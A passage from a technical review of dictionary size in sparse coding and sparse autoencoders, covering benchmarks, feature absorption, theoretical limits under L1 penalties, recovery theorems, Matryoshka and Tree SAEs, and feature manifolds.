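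Chanin found that a version of probing that uses 113 data sets gave the most reliable results, but even this did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. The benchmarks' rankings of very different SAEs were moderately correlated (0.44 on average), but the correlation was only 0.08 for variants of one architecture. His comparisons varied the architecture, the number of active latents and the training run, so they don't provide a new ranking of widths.

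*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids some of these problems by providing synthetic data with 16,384 known features. On these data, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. *SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs of 4,096 latents, assuming that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. It was not designed to test the effects of an overly large dictionary.

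Dictionary width hardly matters for some applications. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used SAE latents to steer CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to improve its image classification. Accuracy was 64.61 per cent with a dictionary 4 times as wide as the input and 64.54 per cent with one 16 times as wide, though the number of active latents also differed. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared how changes of script, wording, language and meaning affected latents in the language model Gemma 3 27B. The results were nearly identical for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents.

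### Agreement between the criteria

For image patches, a small dictionary provides most of the statistical benefit by all of these criteria. Whether it should be overcomplete at all depends on the criterion, the prior and the permitted error. Olshausen and colleagues saw the clearest new families of atoms in dictionaries that were 10 times overcomplete. None of the evidence or coding studies tested dictionaries that large, so they don't show whether those families improve a statistical model.

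No single width performs best on all the SAE tests. The largest dictionary the budget allows is a reasonable choice for replacing a network's activations with an accurate reconstruction. A large dictionary is riskier when a single latent needs to cover every case of a broad concept, because absorption worsens with width. In that case, using a Matryoshka SAE may help more than changing the number of latents.

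## The argument that no single size is correct

Statistical tests and benchmarks favour different dictionary sizes, so it is fair to ask whether a correct size exists at all. "Correct" can mean at least three things here:

- The size equals the number of features in the data. The artificial activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from 50 features have a correct size in this sense.
- A dictionary of that size consists of canonical units, which are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further).
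- The size suits a purpose, such as accurate reconstruction or finding one latent for a broad concept.

If there were a canonical set of features, we could also count them. But a dictionary can have the right number of elements and still contain the wrong ones. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent is active on both features and reconstructs each as an equal mixture of the two, while the other is dead. Training can get stuck there because no small change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone lowers the loss. The total squared error is 1, although two correct latents would reduce it to 0.

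Several sizes can suit different purposes at once, and nobody disputes that. The argument that no single size is correct is aimed at the number of features and at canonical units. It has three premises:

1. Dictionaries of different sizes learn different elements, not just more precise versions of the same ones.
2. The training objective doesn't stop these changes at a meaningful size.
3. No criterion from outside the objective picks out one size either.

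### Different elements at different sizes

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. Larger image dictionaries contain blobs and gratings as well as edges, and larger SAEs contain split, composed and absorbing latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* follows one concept through SAEs of several sizes, trained on a small language model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent is active on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent is inactive on "Lily", which has its own latent.

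However, changes like these would also occur if one size were correct. If the data contain 50 features, an SAE with 40 latents has to mix some of them, and the mixtures disappear once it has enough latents. Not everything changes with size, either, since about 70 per cent of the latents in Peng and colleagues' SAEs of size 4,096 had close counterparts in every larger SAE. The argument therefore needs its second premise, that the changes would never stop.

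### What the objective favours in an unlimited dictionary

Dorrell showed that with an L1 penalty and an ideal search for the coefficients, the best code in an unlimited dictionary has at most one active latent per data point, because one latent aligned with the combined direction of two others can always replace them at a lower L1.

The number of latents can still be finite, because data points can share them. Let $c$ be the constant vector that an SAE adds to every reconstruction, usually called the bias, and let $r$ be the distance from $c$ to a data point. With a latent pointing straight from $c$ to the data point, the best activation $a$ minimises $(r-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which gives

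$$a = \max(r - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

The same latent works for every point on the ray from $c$ in that direction. Points within $\lambda/2$ of $c$ need no latent, since activating one would increase the sparsity penalty by more than it reduced the reconstruction error. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore has one latent for each ray from $c$ that contains at least one point farther than $\lambda/2$ from $c$.

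Training also chooses $c$. When $\lambda$ is small, the best choice is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. The number of rays then depends on the shape of the data:

| Data | Latents needed when λ is small |
|---|---|
| One quantity, at its lowest value more than half the time | 1 |
| One quantity, at its lowest value less than half the time | 2, in opposite directions |
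| Two lines that cross in the middle | 4 |
| Three colours combined with three shapes, all of fixed strength | 9 |
| Points spread around a circle | one per distinct point |

Dorrell confirmed some of these counts by training. A dictionary with 30 latents used only four of them on the crossed lines, and a code with ten latents for a single quantity used two. The second result may explain why some latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 are active on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs and come in pairs with opposite directions. The theory predicts this pattern for a quantity that is rarely at its minimum.

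The number of latents needed in the crossed-line example depends on the bias $c$. If $c$ were fixed at a point off both lines, every data point would lie on its own ray from $c$, and the code would need one latent per data point instead of four in total.

The penalty weight has a more limited effect, because it only removes points close to $c$. On a circle of radius 1, any $\lambda$ below 2 leaves one latent per distinct point and any larger $\lambda$ leaves none, so no value of $\lambda$ makes 16 latents the right number. Another latent can help only where the reconstruction error exceeds $\lambda/2$. With 16 evenly spaced latents and a small $\lambda$, the error halfway between two of them is 2 per cent larger than $\lambda/2$. Adding more latents shrinks this excess but never removes it.

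Real activations are probably more like the circle than the crossed lines. Dorrell gives enough detail about a GPT-2 small SAE with 24,576 latents for a rough check. In that SAE, $\lambda/2$ is about 3 per cent of an activation's distance from the mean, so the penalty exempts almost no activations. The SAE also leaves 14 per cent of the variance unexplained, so a typical residual is about 37 per cent of that distance, or twelve times $\lambda/2$. Some of the residual arises because the encoder chooses coefficients poorly, which extra latents might not fix. Still, an ideal dictionary for this objective would have far more than 24,576 latents.

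One objection is that SAEs may never reach the ideal dictionary. The loss is guaranteed to have no inferior local minima only when the dictionary has at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ data points. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a large gap between theory and training. The synthetic data had 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active at a time, and some features occurred only together with a parent. For a single parent and child, the ideal dictionary merges the two into one latent, as in feature absorption.

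None of Plascencia's 200 main training runs produced such a merged latent, and none recovered the full list of features. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the latent closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.47 to 0.73. The codes also had 10 to 28 times as many active latents as they should have, counting even extremely weak activations. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents raised the share of features with a close match from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

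Plascencia's result means that Dorrell's limit describes what the objective rewards, which may differ from what a particular training run finds. It doesn't mean that training always fails, because these runs all used a plain ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and other experiments on artificial data have recovered the true features.

### The same limit for image dictionaries

Image codes with an L1 penalty minimise the same loss, so the limit applies to them with two changes. First, image atoms can have negative coefficients, so one atom can represent points along a line through $c$ instead of only a ray from it. Second, the usual image objective has no learned bias, which fixes $c$ at zero. A patch, its negative and copies of it at other contrasts can therefore share one atom.

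Few patches of photographs can share an atom in this way, because two patches rarely differ only in contrast or sign. Olshausen and colleagues trained on about a million patches, so their ideal dictionary could have had close to a million atoms, but their largest had 1,024. The limit can't explain why ridges and blobs became distinct at that size, but it gives no reason to expect the dictionary to stop changing beyond 1,024 atoms.

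The original 1996 work also used other penalties, and the result depends on the penalty. A fixed penalty for each active atom again favours one atom per patch. With $\log(1+a^2)$, replacing two atoms with one can raise the total penalty, because small coefficients are penalised very little. One atom with a coefficient of 2 gives a penalty of 1.61, but two identical atoms with coefficients of 1 give a total of 1.39, and four with coefficients of 0.5 give 0.89. If dictionary size were unlimited, adding copies of the same atom could bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. This objective therefore has no natural dictionary size either, although its ideal dictionary is quite different.

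Estimates that photographs support only 1 to 1.3 times as many atoms as dimensions are consistent with this argument, because they come from Bayesian model evidence, which penalises every additional atom.

### Criteria from outside the objective

If the objective does not determine where to stop increasing the dictionary size, some other criterion must. The third premise is that no criterion does. The evidence so far is that the available criteria disagree, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because one criterion could be right and the others wrong.

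For neural networks, the best candidate for a standard that sets the correct dictionary size is probably the network's own computation. On this view, the correct units are the ones the network uses, and the correct size is their number. Researchers first hoped that these units were individual neurons and attention heads, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

This criterion is very hard to apply. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of how the network computes with it, and most SAE evaluations support only the weaker claims. They also cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Such tests are therefore unlikely to identify the correct dictionary size.

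Another option is to start from a list of concepts and ask how many latents it needs. Zhang and colleagues, in their geometric account of SAEs, define a concept as a set of inputs. If every concept needs its own latent, the number of latents equals the number of concepts. If a concept can instead correspond to several latents being active together, far fewer may be enough. By their counting bound, a million concepts need at least:

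| Latents allowed per concept | Minimum number of latents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| up to 2 | 1,414 |
| up to 3 | 182 |

These are lower limits, and the geometry of the activations may rule out such small dictionaries. But they show that even a fixed list of concepts doesn't determine the dictionary's size. People also have to choose the list, and a latent that seems to mix unrelated concepts may match a single concept that human languages have no word for.

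Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width yields a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They recommend training SAEs of several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task, which is the correct size in the third sense.

The two main experiments do not fully establish that no single size is correct. SAE stitching showed that small SAEs miss features, and the meta-SAE showed that a large one contains composites, but an SAE of intermediate size could in principle be both complete and atomic. In the GPT-2 SAEs, however, composites seem to appear before the SAE is complete. Some latents in the SAE of size 1,536 already resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as composites would, while new features were still appearing at size 12,288.

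Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, that their methods can't identify canonical units or the best size for a given task, and that they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their evidence is therefore about the SAEs that people train now. A network could still have canonical units that an SAE of any size would miss.

### Theorems that recover a true dictionary

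Mathematicians have proved that sparse coding can recover a true dictionary, which seems to directly challenge the argument that no single size is correct. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that each data point is $y = Aa$, where the columns of the matrix $A$ are the $m$ true elements and at most $k$ coefficients in $a$ are nonzero. They also assume that two different codes with at most $k$ active elements never give the same data point, which holds when any $2k$ columns of $A$ are linearly independent.

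Given enough varied data, any other dictionary of $m$ elements that reconstructs every point exactly, with at most $k$ elements active per point, must then be the same as $A$ except for the order and scale of its elements.

The reason is easiest to see when $k$ is 1. Every data point then lies on one of $m$ lines, one for each true element. Another dictionary that uses one element per point needs an element on each of those lines, so if it has only $m$ elements, it must have exactly one on each line.

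The proof therefore takes the correct size as given. If the other dictionary can have more than $m$ elements, it need not match the true one. In the example of coloured shapes, a dictionary could contain the six features and all nine combinations, and it would reconstruct a blue square exactly with either one or two active elements.

The data must also be very varied. One version of the theorem uses $k+1$ random examples of every possible set of $k$ elements. That is 45 examples for six elements with two active at a time, but about $4 \times 10^{24}$ for 1,024 elements with ten active. Smaller samples may be enough in practice, but some sets never occur however much data there is. For example, no object is both entirely red and entirely blue, and no input contains a labrador without also containing a dog.

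Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which researchers applied sparse coding to randomly compressed patches of photographs. The resulting dictionary looked like noise, but when the researchers compared the codes with the original patches, they found the familiar edge detectors. So a sparse code of photographs can be reproducible at a given size, but the experiment didn't test whether one size was better than another.

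Two more recent papers apply the same idea to SAEs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs that use the same weights for the encoder and decoder and are trained on reconstruction error alone. It proves that the true features give the lowest loss if they are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive inner product. This holds even if the SAE has more latents than there are features, with the extra latents staying at zero, but the proof that this solution is unique requires the two numbers to be equal.

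When features aren't extremely sparse, an SAE can compute wrong activations even if its feature directions are correct. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, two features point in opposite directions and have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, so the SAE computes an activation of 0.2 for the stronger one and 0 for the other.

The condition on inner products is also hard to satisfy. A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $2n$ directions with no positive inner products between them, so the theorem could cover at most 1,536 features in GPT-2 small. Related features, such as those for two punctuation marks, are likely to have positive inner products.

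Tang and colleagues cover a wider range of SAEs and prove that an SAE with more latents than features can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any feature. For example, if the features are the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), an SAE could have three latents that point along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With suitable encoder weights, these latents reconstruct every non-negative mixture of the two features exactly, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature.

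An L1 penalty can rule out the rotated latents if the features rarely occur together. When one feature is present alone, the penalty is 1.41 with the rotated latents and 1 with the true ones. When both are present at equal strength, the rotated latents have the lower penalty, at 1.41 against 2. This is one reason recovery theorems assume very sparse features.

Tang and colleagues improved recovery in their experiments by fixing some of the latents to known feature directions, a technique they call feature anchoring. However, it requires knowing some of the feature directions in advance.

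Together, the theorems make it reasonable to talk about a true number of features if the data are sparse sums of features from a fixed list. They can't establish that photographs or activations have this form. They also don't give a way to find the number, because the uniqueness proofs assume that the dictionary already has the right size.

### Dictionaries that hold several levels

If small dictionaries are good at general concepts and large ones at specific concepts, one dictionary could perhaps hold both. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, does this by training dictionaries of several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$ inside one another. The first $m_1$ latents form the smallest dictionary, the first $m_2$ form the next, and so on. Each one has to reconstruct the input without the latents that come after it:

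$$\text{loss} = \sum_j \Big\lVert x - c - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} a_i d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Training adds a sparsity penalty or uses BatchTopK to limit the number of active latents.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent latent, and the child latent appears only in larger ones. On the input $p + q$, which contains both features, the smallest dictionary reconstructs $p$ if the latents are separate, with a squared error of 1. With absorption, the parent latent is inactive and the smallest dictionary's error rises to 2. Absorption still reduces the L1 by 0.59, but, ignoring shrinkage, it lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

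On artificial data with a known tree of features, a standard SAE absorbed parent features into their children, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered both with only small errors. Both SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features, so this test, like the theorems, assumed that the correct size was known.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on Gemma 2 2B, the nested dictionaries had less absorption and fewer signs of composed latents than standard SAEs. They were also better at finding and removing particular concepts, and these scores often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. But reconstruction was slightly worse, and training took somewhat longer. Hedging is another drawback, because the smallest dictionary still has too few latents for all the features.

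The experimenter still chooses the total number of latents and the sizes of the inner dictionaries, which set the boundaries between them. If a parent and child fall between the same two boundaries, every inner dictionary contains both or neither, so the extra loss terms don't discourage absorption.

One version of the Matryoshka SAE draws the boundaries of its nested dictionaries at random for each batch, so any two latents are sometimes on different sides of a boundary. The experimenter then has to choose a probability distribution for the boundaries instead of the boundaries themselves. A Matryoshka SAE can replace a series of SAEs of different sizes, and choosing too large a total size does less harm, but it doesn't show which sizes suit the data.

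*Tree SAE* describes a design that explicitly builds in the hierarchy. It arranges the latents in layers and gives each latent in a later layer either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child can be active only when its parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer.

The number of children per parent changes during training. The algorithm adds up the loss on the inputs where each parent is active, then shares out the children so that the smallest loss per child is as large as possible. For example, if three parents have total losses of 90, 30 and 10 and there are six children to assign, the parents get five, one and zero. Only dead children move to a new parent. Concepts that are common or poorly reconstructed can therefore have more subdivisions than others, and the experimenter doesn't have to decide how finely to divide each one.

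Cao and colleagues, who developed Tree SAEs, tested them on GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents. Tree SAEs had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. However, Tree SAEs had slightly more composed latents than Matryoshka SAEs. They also had many dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid tree structure.

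The tree isn't always meaningful either. A latent that is active on a fifth of all tokens can look like the parent of almost any other latent. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times and dates was weakly active wherever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was. To filter out such pairs, Cao and colleagues also require the parent's direction to match the child's concept. Tree SAEs produced more pairs that passed this test than other SAEs did, but some of their pairs still failed.

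In tree SAEs, training determines where the dictionary is finer, but the experimenter still sets how fine it is overall by choosing the number of layers and the size of each one.

These designs weaken the second premise because they change the objective so that general latents can remain as the dictionary grows. Dorrell showed that separate latents for a parent and child aren't stable under an ordinary L1 penalty. But besides keeping the general latents, canonical units would have to stay the same under a different choice of layers or inner dictionaries, and neither design guarantees that.

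### The manifold as the unit

A third reply is that researchers should count the shapes that latents describe rather than the latents themselves. If a concept lies on a circle, 8 latents or 16 latents can describe the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest treating such shapes as the units of interpretation. In their model, an activation is a sum of points on a few feature manifolds. The usual model, with one direction per feature, is the special case in which every manifold is a ray.

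This would explain why repeated training runs can produce different latents. Each run can tile the same manifold in a different, equally good way. The manifolds might still be unique. If so, the number of manifolds and the dimensions of each could have correct values, even though the number of tiles doesn't.

Two steerable filters are enough to produce the first derivative of a Gaussian at every angle, and that number does not depend on any sparsity penalty.

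The dictionary still has to be large enough to include elements from every manifold. If we treat the ridges in an image dictionary as tiles of one manifold and the blobs as tiles of another, the exact number of each doesn't matter. But a small dictionary may contain no blobs at all, and a researcher using it would then miss the second manifold.

It is also unclear where one manifold ends and another begins. Llama 3.1 8B represents colours on a curved surface, with hue as a circular coordinate and lightness as a second coordinate. A researcher could count this surface as one unit or as two, hue and lightness. Defining the unit as a manifold therefore doesn't solve the "blue square" problem, which arises for manifolds as it does for latents.

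Researchers need a reliable way to find the manifolds. If they already have a concept in mind, they can vary it in a set of prompts and look at the shape of the activations. Bhalla and colleagues did this for temperature and colour. To find manifolds that nobody has thought of, they group the latents of a trained SAE. They call this the best current option but an unreliable one, because many latents respond to parts of several concepts. They also leave open whether these shapes are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.
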